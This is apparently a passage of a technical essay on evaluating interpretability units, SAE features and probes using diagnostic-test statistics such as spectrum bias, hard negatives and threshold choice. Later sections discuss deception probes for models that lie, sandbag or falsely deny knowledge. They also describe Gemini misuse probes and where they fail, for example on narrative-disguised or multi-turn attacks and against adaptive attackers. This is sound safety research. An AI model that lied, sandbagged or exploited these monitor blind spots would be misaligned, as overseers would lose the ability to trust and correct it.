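The finding that most alarms are false very probably holds. For half of them to be true, fc6.1199 would need a false-positive rate of about 0.14%, and Gale and colleagues report that at least 96% of alarms were false for every unit they tested. But this is partly because Monarchs are rare in this dataset, at one image in 581. On a balanced dataset, the unit would have a PPV of 89%, given a sensitivity of 94.2% and a false-positive rate of 12.2%. The unit with an informedness of 0.91 must have an AUROC of at least 0.91, so it separates Monarchs from other images well.

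Gale and colleagues acknowledge that whether to call such a unit a detector is partly a matter of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some single threshold, the unit should have more hits than misses (sensitivity above 50%) and more hits than false alarms (PPV above 50%). The case against fc6.1199 is that its high PPV and its high sensitivity occur at different thresholds.

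They found the same pattern in a unit that earlier researchers had classed as a bus detector in another image network, VGG-16. Among 100,000 test images, 300 of which showed buses, the unit activated at least slightly for 99% of the bus images and 49% of the others. Of the 100 images that activated it most strongly, 53 showed buses. Counting any activation as firing gives a likelihood ratio of about 2. Counting only the top 100 raises the ratio to about 375 but lowers sensitivity to 18%.

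A unit's strongest activations can suggest two different names for it, one from generated pictures and another from real photographs. Gale and colleagues used an image generator to produce pictures that strongly activate a unit, then asked people what object they saw. In the two hidden layers tested, fewer than 5% of units had pictures in which at least 80% of the viewers saw an object. When viewers agreed on an object, it matched the class of the unit's most activating real photograph in only about a third of cases in one layer and a quarter in the other.

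### From neuron descriptions to look-alike texts

Text doesn't come with every passage labeled for the concepts it contains, so researchers who want to find missed cases in a language model have to find or write suitable inputs. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) treated a description of a neuron as a claim that the neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to the described concept. They tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and found high error rates even for the descriptions with the highest confidence.

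When a unit fails this kind of test, either the unit or its description may be at fault. If a neuron called "fruit" does not respond to a text about pears, it may respond only to citrus fruit, or it may respond to fruit unreliably. Tian and colleagues wanted to isolate unreliable responses, so they generated their look-alike texts from a feature's activating examples instead of a description. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short excerpts, including the ten that activated the feature most strongly, and the model wrote about ten new texts.

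They sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B model, and 2,061 passed their filters. Most did well. Of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower, and 23 had 0.2 or lower. Each sensitivity was estimated from only ten texts, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. If all 1,347 features truly fired on 80% of such texts, about 44 would still score 0.5 or lower. But almost none would score 0.2 or lower, so chance cannot explain the 23.

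Tian and colleagues also checked whether the generated texts were at fault. Human raters compared 102 texts with a feature's activating examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated.

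These figures cover only texts similar to a feature's own examples. When Tian and colleagues added automated descriptions to the prompt in early trials, the resulting texts activated the features less often. The researchers suspected that the descriptions were sometimes too general. If so, a feature would miss more of the cases that fit its description than the reported sensitivity suggests.

The filters add another bias, towards common features and ones that need little context. Tian and colleagues kept only features that had at least 15 activating examples in two million tokens and still fired on at least 90% of their own excerpts after shortening. These filters excluded a larger share of features in wider SAEs, 51% at a width of about 65,000 and 79% at about a million. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 to 0.85–0.87 between those widths, and the decline persisted under different filter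 cut-offs and after adjusting for how often features fire. If the excluded features are less sensitive than the rest, the real decline is steeper. But they may just need more context than an excerpt of about 20 tokens provides, and the test cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

### Feature absorption

The way SAEs are trained is one cause of missed cases. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studies *feature absorption*, in which a feature seems to track a general concept but does not fire on some examples because a more specific feature fires instead. For instance, a "mathematics" feature might fire on geometry and calculus but not on algebra, because the SAE has a separate "algebra" feature.

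A small example shows why training would favour this. Suppose the model represents mathematics and algebra as perpendicular directions m and g, each of length 1. Text about geometry has the activation m, and text about algebra, which is also mathematics, has m + g. An SAE could learn one feature for each direction. Both would then fire with a value of 1 on algebra, for a total activity of 2.

Alternatively, the "algebra" feature could learn the combined direction (m + g)/√2. It would then reproduce m + g with a value of √2, or about 1.41, while the "mathematics" feature stayed at zero. The "mathematics" feature can do this by computing max(0, (m − g) · x), which is 1 for geometry and 0 for algebra. Both solutions reconstruct every input perfectly, but the second has less total activity, so its training penalty is smaller.

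Suppose a "mathematics" feature fires on all mathematical text except algebra, and on nothing else. If algebra makes up 30% of the mathematical text in a dataset, the feature has a sensitivity of 70%. Its PPV is still 100%, and its strongest activations are all mathematics, so the examples used to name it would not reveal the exception. In practice, the exceptions can be much less orderly. *DECODE* (2026), a study of failures in automated naming, describes features that divide mathematics-related terms between them with no discernible distinction.

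Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in features for a word's first letter, a concept whose correct labels are always known. They began with sparse probes, which predict the letter from only k SAE features. Allowing a second feature made little difference for N but raised the F1 score sharply for L, which indicates that the SAE had split the concept of L across features. They found more absorption in SAEs that were wider or allowed fewer features to fire at once. In their summary of the paper, they describe SAE features that look like classifiers but are much less reliable than linear probes.

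### Misses near the cutoff

Besides absorption, competition between features can make a feature inactive. TopK SAEs score every feature on each token and keep only the k highest, so a feature can drop out when others score higher, even if its own score is unchanged. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied these SAEs by paraphrasing texts and measuring how often a feature that was active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase.

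In SAEs trained on GPT-2, common features activated reliably, but rare ones, active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, often failed to activate when their concept was present. Huang, Jiang and colleagues varied the width and k separately to find out why. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare features from 0.65 to 0.50, while changing the width had almost no effect. A larger k also improved reconstruction, so an SAE can score better on the usual measure of quality while its rare features become less sensitive.

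This appears to contradict Tian and colleagues, who found lower sensitivity in wider SAEs and higher sensitivity when more features were active. The SAEs differ in design and size, but the choice of examples probably matters too. Tian and colleagues started mostly from a feature's strongest activations, whereas Huang, Jiang and colleagues counted every activation, including those barely past the cutoff. Features nearest the cutoff were no longer active in the paraphrase 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. A feature can therefore be very stable on the examples used to name it and unstable on many others.

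Some of these losses may not be errors, because a rare feature might respond to a particular wording that the paraphrase removes. But Huang, Jiang and colleagues reduced the losses by training SAEs so that the features active on a text still rank above their closest competitors on a paraphrase of it. This raised the sensitivity of rare features by about nine percentage points on new texts, with little change in reconstruction.

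### Concepts without a feature of their own

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind say one known flaw of SAEs is that seemingly interpretable features have many false negatives. They tested whether SAE features could detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised by *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A linear probe on the model's activations was almost perfect, with an AUROC above 0.99 even on jailbreaks it had not seen in training. The best single SAE feature could not even fit the training data. Combining about 20 features worked well on familiar kinds of requests but noticeably less well on new ones.

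These results show that a model's activations can contain the information needed to detect a concept even when no single SAE feature captures it. Smith and colleagues offer several possible explanations, including that the SAE failed to learn the concept cleanly and that harmful intent is not one concept in the model. In the second case, even a perfect SAE would have no single feature for it. Because AUROC combines missed cases with false alarms, the results do not show how much of the single feature's failure came from missed cases.

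The team then gave SAE research a lower priority, and one member later named low sensitivity and missing features among the reasons. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the probing experiments were a poor test of SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE perfectly separated a model's activations into understandable concepts, probes restricted to a few of its features might generalise no better than ordinary probes. This is a fair objection to judging SAEs in general by the results on new jailbreaks. It is a weaker defence of the claim that a single feature detects a concept, because that feature must first work on the familiar requests.

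Missing features may be common. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on synthetic data whose true features they knew, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. A search for the feature that best matches a concept will return one even if the SAE has no feature for that concept. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat concepts as sets of inputs and show that finding the best unit for a concept and finding the best concept for a unit can give different answers. For example, if an SAE has no feature for legal text in general, its best match might be a feature that fires only on contracts.

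## Curated test inputs and spectrum bias

Labelling some of the inputs that do not activate a unit corrects the estimate of its sensitivity on one dataset, but the unit may still perform much worse in use if that dataset is made up of easy examples. For example, a researcher could test a "deception" probe by comparing blatant lies with recipes and weather reports, and get near-perfect results even if the probe cannot distinguish a lie from a short story.

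### Severe cases and healthy controls

Many medical tests have looked excellent in early studies and then proved useless to doctors. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, reviewed a series of investigations to find out why. One cause was that the studies included too narrow a range of patients, both with and without the disease, which can inflate sensitivity and specificity. Researchers now call this error *spectrum bias*.

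Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, imagine evaluating a pregnancy test at an antenatal clinic. The women there are either definitely pregnant or friends and relatives who very probably are not. The test would appear more accurate there than in the wider community, where some women are in the first weeks of pregnancy. The choice of controls, the people without the condition, also matters because few markers respond to only one disease. B-type natriuretic peptide, a blood marker for heart failure, can also be high in people with kidney failure. A study with only healthy controls would miss these false positives.

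Case-control studies are especially prone to spectrum bias. They recruit people known to have the disease separately from people known not to have it, and *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a textbook chapter, warns that both groups tend to be more clear-cut than patients in practice. Most probing datasets have the same design, with examples of the concept from one source and everything else from another.

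We can measure the inflation with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the positive likelihood ratio divided by the negative one. For the legal-text feature it is 36. Among 218 evaluations of medical tests, those that compared diseased patients with a separate control group had odds ratios about three times as high as those that used a clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). If the feature's odds ratio were inflated threefold, the true value would be 12 and, with sensitivity still at 80%, its specificity would be 75% instead of 90%. In a later analysis of 487 studies, the estimated inflation from using severe cases and healthy controls was nearly fivefold, but only five studies had that design, and the confidence interval was 0.6 to 37.

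Studies with different designs may also differ in other ways. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad, 2026) avoided this difficulty by changing only the controls. It tested four neural networks that score a chest X-ray by comparing it with written descriptions of tuberculosis and of its absence. Each network scored the same 200 tuberculosis images, with either 800 images of healthy people or 800 of people with other illnesses as controls.

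| Network | AUROC against healthy controls | AUROC against sick controls |
|---|---|---|
| MedSigLIP | 0.953 | 0.647 |
| BioMedCLIP | 0.872 | 0.611 |
| CheXficient | 0.865 | 0.725 |
| OpenCLIP (not a medical model) | 0.602 | 0.527 |

The base rate was 20% in both comparisons, so it cannot explain the drop. On another dataset, CheXficient's AUROC for tuberculosis was 0.945 against X-rays with no abnormal finding, 0.466 against pneumonia and 0.372 against lung tumours. An X-ray showing a lung tumour usually got a higher tuberculosis score than one showing tuberculosis. A study with only healthy controls would have made CheXficient look like a good tuberculosis detector. The networks may be responding largely to how abnormal a chest looks. One of the descriptions of "no tuberculosis" was of a normal chest X-ray, which would encourage this.

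### Sensitivity and specificity are not fixed

The tutorial *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as "inherently stable measures", although it adds that they can vary with prevalence in practice. The usual reasoning is that adding legal passages to a sample doesn't change the proportions within each column of the two-by-two table. This is correct if the added passages are of the same kind as those already there, but populations with different base rates usually also differ in the kinds of cases they contain.

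Usher-Smith and colleagues show this with a simulation. Each person has a true value of some trait, such as blood glucose, and has the disease if the value is above a cut-off. The test measures the trait with some error, so it mostly misclassifies people close to the cut-off. Shifting the population's values up or down changes both the prevalence and how many people with and without the disease are near the cut-off. As a result, sensitivity and specificity varied by 30%, and the likelihood ratios varied tenfold.

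They then simulated a population with two well-separated groups, like those a case-control study might recruit. At a prevalence of 20%, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99%, compared with 85% and 95% in the first population at the same prevalence. Sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on the number of borderline cases, which often changes with prevalence, and not on prevalence itself.

Their example of a doctor choosing a test for bacterial infection shows the practical effect. A case-control study reports 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity, while a study in the general population reports 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. If 10% of the doctor's patients have an infection, the PPV is 78% using the case-control figures and 50% using the general-population figures. Bayes' rule corrects for the base rate but does not remove this error.

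Real studies show the same kind of variation. Across 6,909 accuracy studies from Cochrane reviews, the odds of detecting a true case were 1.47 times as high in the highest-prevalence studies of each meta-analysis as in the lowest-prevalence ones, and the odds of correctly clearing a non-case were 0.47 times as high. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the low-prevalence studies would therefore have about 85% and 81% in the high-prevalence ones, and its positive likelihood ratio would fall from 8 to about 4.5. *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues, 2013), a smaller analysis of 23 meta-analyses, found that prevalence had a significant effect on sensitivity or specificity in eight of them. Specificity tended to fall as prevalence rose, while sensitivity had no consistent trend. *A systematic review classifies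 sources of bias and variation* instead found generally stronger effects on sensitivity, so the direction and size of the effect are hard to predict for any particular test.

Hospital patients without a given disease often have another one, which makes them hard to tell apart from true cases. A balanced dataset for probing units also has a high base rate, but its inputs without the concept may be easier to classify than ordinary text because the researcher took them from an unrelated source.

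### A deception unit on fiction

A *hard negative* is an input that resembles the concept or mentions it but does not contain it. For a deception unit, a novel with a lying narrator is one, and so is an essay on how to spot a liar. Suppose the unit fires on 1% of neutral text and on 30% of fiction and discussion of lying. If h is the share of such hard negatives among all inputs without deception, then

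false-positive rate = 0.01(1 − h) + 0.30h = 0.01 + 0.29h

The table also assumes a sensitivity of 95%.

| Share of hard negatives | Specificity | Positive likelihood ratio | Share of false alarms that are hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% | 95 | 0% |
| 1% | 98.7% | 74 | 23% |
| 5% | 97.6% | 39 | 61% |
| 10% | 96.1% | 24 | 77% |
| 20% | 93.2% | 14 | 88% |

Specificity falls only from 99% to 93%, but false alarms rise almost sevenfold. Hard negatives produce half of all false alarms once they make up just over 3% of the inputs without deception. A company that tested the unit on neutral text and then installed it on a creative writing service would find that the same unit fired more often than expected.

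The unit's specificity depends on the mix of inputs, so it is better described by two false-positive rates, 1% for ordinary negatives and 30% for hard negatives. Anyone who knows the mix of inputs on another service can combine these rates to estimate the unit's specificity there. A dataset made up entirely of hard negatives would give a specificity of 70%, which is as misleading for ordinary traffic as 99% is for a writing service.

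### The dataset can change the name

Researchers who name a unit from its strongest activations can be misled by the dataset before they estimate the unit's accuracy. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for patterns in the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT, an early language model. A neuron's top sentences could seem to share one simple concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. Ordinary text collections cover only narrow parts of the language, so each can make a neuron's complicated response look simple.

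In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) reported a similar problem in image models. Explaining the same model with a different set of labelled images could produce a different explanation. These are older models, but the reason applies to any network. If every legal passage in a dataset is in formal English, and nothing else in it is formal, no analysis of that dataset can distinguish a "legal text" unit from a "formal English" unit. Adding formal letters and scientific articles would make it possible to tell them apart.

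### Deception probes

Deception probes are the best-studied example of this problem. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on simple factual statements. Each statement appeared once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one, and the probe learned to tell which instruction the model had received. They left the last five tokens of each statement out of the training data, so the probe usually could not rely on whether the statement turned out to be true.

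Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the probe built with this simple recipe had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests in which models concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations, although its training data contained nothing like either situation. But it also fired on some completely honest responses. Later work on probes of this type found that they often flag fiction and role-play. One suggested explanation is that they separate the recall of facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction, more than they separate lying from honesty.

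Natarajan and colleagues applied the recipe to ten deception datasets, using Google's Gemma 2 9B. The average AUROC was 0.689, but the results varied widely across datasets.

| Dataset | What the deception involves | Original prompt pair | Best specialised prompt pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Lies told under explicit instruction | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | Fabricated information | 0.842 | 0.901 |
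| Sandbagging | Deliberately poor performance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | Lies told under pressure about facts the model knows | 0.374 | 0.697 |

An AUROC of 0.374 means that honest answers tended to score higher than lies. A researcher who tested the deception detector only on the convincing game would therefore report that it was excellent, even though it performs worse than chance on another kind of deception.

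To see what controls this, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and ways of choosing tokens. The instructions explained about 71% of the variation in performance, compared with less than 3% each for the layer and the facts. They then wrote pairs of instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure. Using the single probe that did best on a small validation set raised the average AUROC to 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but that choice relied on the test results, so the figure is an upper limit and the method can't be used on unlabelled data. Experiments with synthetic data suggest that some of this gain is achievable if the kind of deception is known in advance.

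Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate lies from honest answers within almost every dataset, but a probe trained on one kind of lie often fails on another. Testing on a random split of a dataset gives very little evidence about new kinds of deception, because the training and test data have the same spectrum.

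### Liars' Bench and identical answers

Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built the Liars' Bench benchmark to cover a wider range of lies. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that it contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four openly available models, in seven datasets. A statement counts as a lie if the model consistently asserts the opposite when it has no reason to lie. The benchmark sets each probe's threshold so that it flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. At that threshold, probes trained with honest and deceptive instructions perform close to chance on most of the datasets.

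In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has been shown to know it. The benchmark's standard probe for Llama 3.3 70B, one of the four models, had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset, far worse than chance. A similar probe on the model's middle layer ranked the answers well but flagged none of the lies at the benchmark's threshold.

Of Llama's 139 lies in this dataset, 125 were denials of knowledge. Checking whether a reply denies knowing the answer gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations, so a unit that responded to the words "I do not know" would look like a very good lie detector. The right hard negative is an honest denial in the same words. Al Zami and colleagues found 190 replies from Llama that said exactly "I do not know the answer"; 78 were lies and 112 were true.

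They used these replies to test a promising alternative to ordinary probes. They had each model play deceptive and honest characters, averaged the activations for each group, and used the difference between the averages as a lie detector. Including characters who falsely deny knowledge improved its ranking on the hardest dataset. But on Llama and Qwen, another of the four models, the main versions did no better on the identically worded replies than random directions could, so the improvement had come mostly from the wording.

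Another of their detectors compares questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. It separated lies from honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. The lies and honest denials still follow different questions, so even this test controls only for the wording of the reply. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds to flag 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

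Giving a lie detector more of the model's activations is no substitute for training it on a wider range of lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tested this on Liars' Bench data, starting with the reply text, then adding word probabilities, and then adding progressively more hidden layers. Access to one hidden layer was crucial for detecting lies. For kinds of lie absent from the training data, however, adding more layers did not always help, though larger probes continued to do better.

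### Probes for Gemini

Google has used probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are difficult to detect because many harmless ones look similar. The paper's hard negatives include a request to explain how attackers carried out the 2017 Equifax data breach, and conversations about security that never become malicious.

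Kramár and colleagues tested each detector on nine kinds of input. The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to classify the requests. The linear and attention probes follow earlier designs, and the windowed probe is the new design they chose for further experiments.

| Input | Linear probe | Attention probe | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
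| **False-positive rate** | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short hard negatives | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Hard negatives over several turns | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Share of attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
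| Attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as a narrative | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The earlier designs failed almost completely on long prompts. The ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code, and Kramár and colleagues built the long attacks in a similar way. The linear probe averages its scores over all tokens, so a harmful request that takes up 1,000 of 900,000 tokens gets only about a thousandth of the weight.

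Using the highest token score instead of the average prevents this dilution but gives long prompts many more chances to cause a false alarm. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-ten-million chance of scoring above the threshold, the probe would flag 0.01% of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens and about 9% of those with 900,000. One tested probe, which summed the highest scores from 20 separate scoring rules, missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

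The windowed probe averages over each stretch of ten tokens, with weights that depend on the activations, and takes the highest average. Although it was trained only on short prompts and conversations, it missed just 3% of attacks in long prompts. Designs found by AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to improve programs by trial and error, performed about equally well. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts missed 1.3% of the attacks in them, down from 88%, but training it was 22 times as expensive.

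Combining a probe with a language model also helped. The probe classified the clear cases and passed the roughly 8% of inputs with intermediate scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower overall error than either detector alone, though the error bars were wide.

Hard negatives remained a problem even though the training data included both kinds. The windowed probe flagged short hard negatives about ten times as often as ordinary short prompts. Its rate for hard-negative conversations is imprecise. Every rate reported for those conversations is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that there were only 61 of them and that the windowed probe flagged seven. The 95% interval would then run from about 6% to 22%.

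The attacks that developed over several turns or were disguised as narratives also remained hard to detect. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They suspect that wrong labels explain some of the errors. No detector was best on every kind of input. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer of the disguised attacks but flagged more of the hard negatives.

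A single score can hide a detector's failures on one kind of input. Kramár and colleagues summarise each detector with a weighted error that counts false alarms on ordinary inputs ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because real attacks are very rare. The linear probe's weighted error is only 6.2%, even though it misses almost every attack in a long prompt.

### Building a better test set

To build a representative test set, a researcher first describes where the unit will be used. For a monitor, that might be all requests to a particular service in a given month. The researcher then draws inputs at random from that source, including those that labellers find difficult. Excluding them would repeat the spectrum bias in the pregnancy test example. Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend developing a test on one group of people and evaluating it on another, with a wide range of disease states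 in each. Similarly, Kramár and colleagues trained on ordinary traffic from one Google product and tested on traffic from another.

Random sampling alone often requires too many inputs to measure a unit's performance on rare cases precisely. If 2% of harmless inputs are hard negatives, a random sample of 1,000 harmless inputs contains about 20 of them. For a unit that fires on 30% of hard negatives, the standard error of the estimated firing rate would be about ten percentage points. Adding 280 more hard negatives would reduce it to less than three. Pooling the raw counts from this enriched set would cause bias, but the set is legitimate if the researcher reports the rate for each kind of input separately or weights each kind by its share of real use before combining them.

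For example, the windowed probe's false-positive rate on short prompts was 0.7% for ordinary prompts and 6.7% for hard negatives. On a general service where 1% of harmless prompts are hard negatives like the security questions in the test, the combined rate would be 0.8%. At a security company where 80% are, it would be 5.5%. These estimates depend on the test's hard negatives resembling real ones, which is a strong assumption if a language model wrote them.

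The separate categories also include only the confusions that somebody thought of. Running the unit on a large random sample of real inputs and reading its false alarms can reveal others, and the researcher can then collect more examples of them. Missed cases also need to be broken down by kind, because a detector that catches instructed lies may miss false denials of knowledge. Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to decide which kinds of deception they are worried about and choose probes to match. The unit's name should then cover only what it has been shown to detect, for instance "instructed lying" instead of "deception".

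Easy datasets are still useful early on, when a researcher has many candidate units and little money for labels. A unit that cannot separate blatant lies from weather reports is not worth testing further. Hard datasets can disprove a broad claim even when they are not representative. The 190 identical denials are enough to show that a detector which treats them all alike is not detecting lies about knowledge, although they cannot be used to estimate how often models lie.

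## Choosing a threshold and keeping it valid

A well-built test set gives an accurate sensitivity and false-positive rate, but only at the threshold the researcher used to count firings. The Monarch butterfly unit, for example, had a high PPV at one threshold and a high sensitivity at another. Anyone who calls a unit a detector therefore has to pick one threshold, and users of the unit have to check that the threshold still works after the inputs or the model change.

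### Cut-offs in common use

Some cut-offs decide whether a unit fires on an input. Others decide whether the unit counts as a detector at all.

| Cut-off | What it decides | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Any activation above zero | Whether the unit fires | Even the weakest activation signals the concept |
| A top percentile of activations | Whether the unit fires | The concept is about as common as the percentile |
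| IoU above 0.04 | Whether the unit is a detector | A small overlap with the concept is enough |
| Precision above 0.75 among the 60 strongest inputs | Whether the unit is a detector | The strongest activations are typical of the rest |
| A fixed false-positive rate, such as 1% | Whether the unit fires | Test inputs without the concept resemble those met in use |

*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, uses the first rule and computes PPV, sensitivity and F1 for every SAE feature at a cut-off of zero. The meaning of this cut-off depends on the design of the SAE. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) contrasts standard SAEs, where a feature is active if its weighted sum is positive, with JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold during training, and TopK SAEs, where the score a feature needs depends on the scores of the other features. In BatchTopK SAEs, the score needed also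 depends on the other inputs in the batch, so a feature may fire on a text in one batch but not in another. *MetaSAEs* (2026) removes this dependence on the batch by giving each feature a fixed threshold, set on five million tokens so that the feature fires about as often as before.

Neuron activations are rarely exactly zero, so percentile cut-offs are common for them. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared units in image models with pixel-by-pixel labels and counted a unit as firing wherever its activation was in its top 0.5%. *ConceptGuard* (2025), a jailbreak detector built on SAE features, tries the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of each feature, as well as the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation.

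A percentile threshold fixes how often the unit fires, whatever the base rate of the concept. If a unit fires on a share α of inputs and the concept is present in a share p, sensitivity cannot exceed α/p and PPV cannot exceed p/α. With α at 0.5%, sensitivity is at most 10% for a concept that fills 5% of pixels, and PPV is at most 2% for one that fills 0.01%. Setting α equal to p removes both limits. *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* describes a cutoff chosen this way as useful for estimating how common a condition is, but not for screening or diagnosis.

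Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its IoU with a concept exceeds 0.04. IoU is related to PPV and sensitivity by

1/IoU = 1/PPV + 1/sensitivity − 1

so a unit whose PPV and sensitivity are both 7.7% has an IoU of 0.04. More than nine in ten of the pixels it fires on lack the concept, and it misses more than nine in ten of those that have it. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors in each network but not how the networks rank. This is a good defence of their comparisons between networks, though it doesn't justify calling any particular unit a detector.

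The 0.75 rule comes from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They showed crowd workers the 60 images that most strongly activated a unit and asked them to name the common theme and mark the images that did not fit. For about 60% of the units in each layer, more than 75% of the images fit the theme. Since the workers chose the name after seeing the images, the name was bound to fit most of them. The rule also sets a very high activation threshold, since 60 images are only one in 12,000 in Gale and colleagues' AlexNet data.

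Monitors usually use a threshold that gives a fixed false-positive rate, such as the 1% in Liars' Bench. This limits the false alarms the operator has to handle, but it doesn't account for how rare the concept is.

### Youden's index and the cost rule

Medicine has two general rules for choosing a threshold. The more popular is to maximise *Youden's index*, J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. *New patient-oriented summary measure of net total gain in certainty* traces the index to a 1950 paper by Youden. Gale and colleagues call the same quantity informedness. On a ROC plot, J is the height of the curve above the diagonal.

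The other rule starts from the costs of the two kinds of error. Suppose a unit has a certain activation on an input, and let L be the likelihood ratio of that activation, meaning how much more probable it is when the concept is present. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the concept is present are L × p/(1 − p). Firing risks a false alarm and silence risks a miss, so firing has the lower expected cost when

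L > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

The first factor on the right is the odds against the concept before looking at the unit.

L applies to one level of activation, so it differs from the likelihood ratio of a cut-off, which pools every level above it. The legal-text feature has a likelihood ratio of 8 when any activation counts as a detection, but this combines strong activations, with a ratio of 50, and weak ones, with a ratio of only 3.3 (they occur in 30% of legal passages and 9% of others). If the base rate is 10% and misses and false alarms are equally bad, L must exceed 9, so only strong activations should count. Counting only those produces 59 errors in the 1,000 passages. Counting any activation gives a higher Youden's index (0.70 against 0.49) but produces 110 errors, more than the 100 from a feature that never fired.

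If higher activation is always stronger evidence, J peaks where L passes 1. Maximising J therefore gives the same threshold as the cost rule when a miss is (1 − p)/p times as bad as a false alarm. *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs* describes J as giving equal weight to false positives and false negatives, but J gives equal weight only to their rates. At a base rate of 0.1%, maximising J treats one miss as being as bad as 999 false alarms. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* adds that this implicit cost ratio changes whenever the test is used in a population with a different base rate, and urges researchers to state their costs openly.

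Youden's rule and the cost rule can give quite different thresholds. Suppose a probe detects requests to write malware, and its scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 3 on malware requests and 0 on other requests. Its AUROC is 0.98. One request in 1,000 is for malware, and the operator considers a miss as bad as 20 false alarms. The likelihood ratio at a score of x is L = exp(3x − 4.5). Youden's rule sets L to 1, which gives a threshold of 1.5. The cost rule sets L to 999/20, or about 50, which gives a threshold of 2.8.

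| Rule | Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | False alarms per million | Misses per million | PPV | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's index | 1.50 | 93% | 6.7% | 66,740 | 67 | 1.4% | 68,080 |
| Fixed 1% false-positive rate | 2.33 | 75% | 1.0% | 9,990 | 250 | 7.0% | 14,990 |
| Cost rule | 2.80 | 58% | 0.25% | 2,524 | 422 | 19% | 10,964 |
| Never fire | – | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1,000 | – | 20,000 |

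At Youden's threshold, the probe does more than three times as much harm as having no probe, even though it separates the two kinds of request very well.

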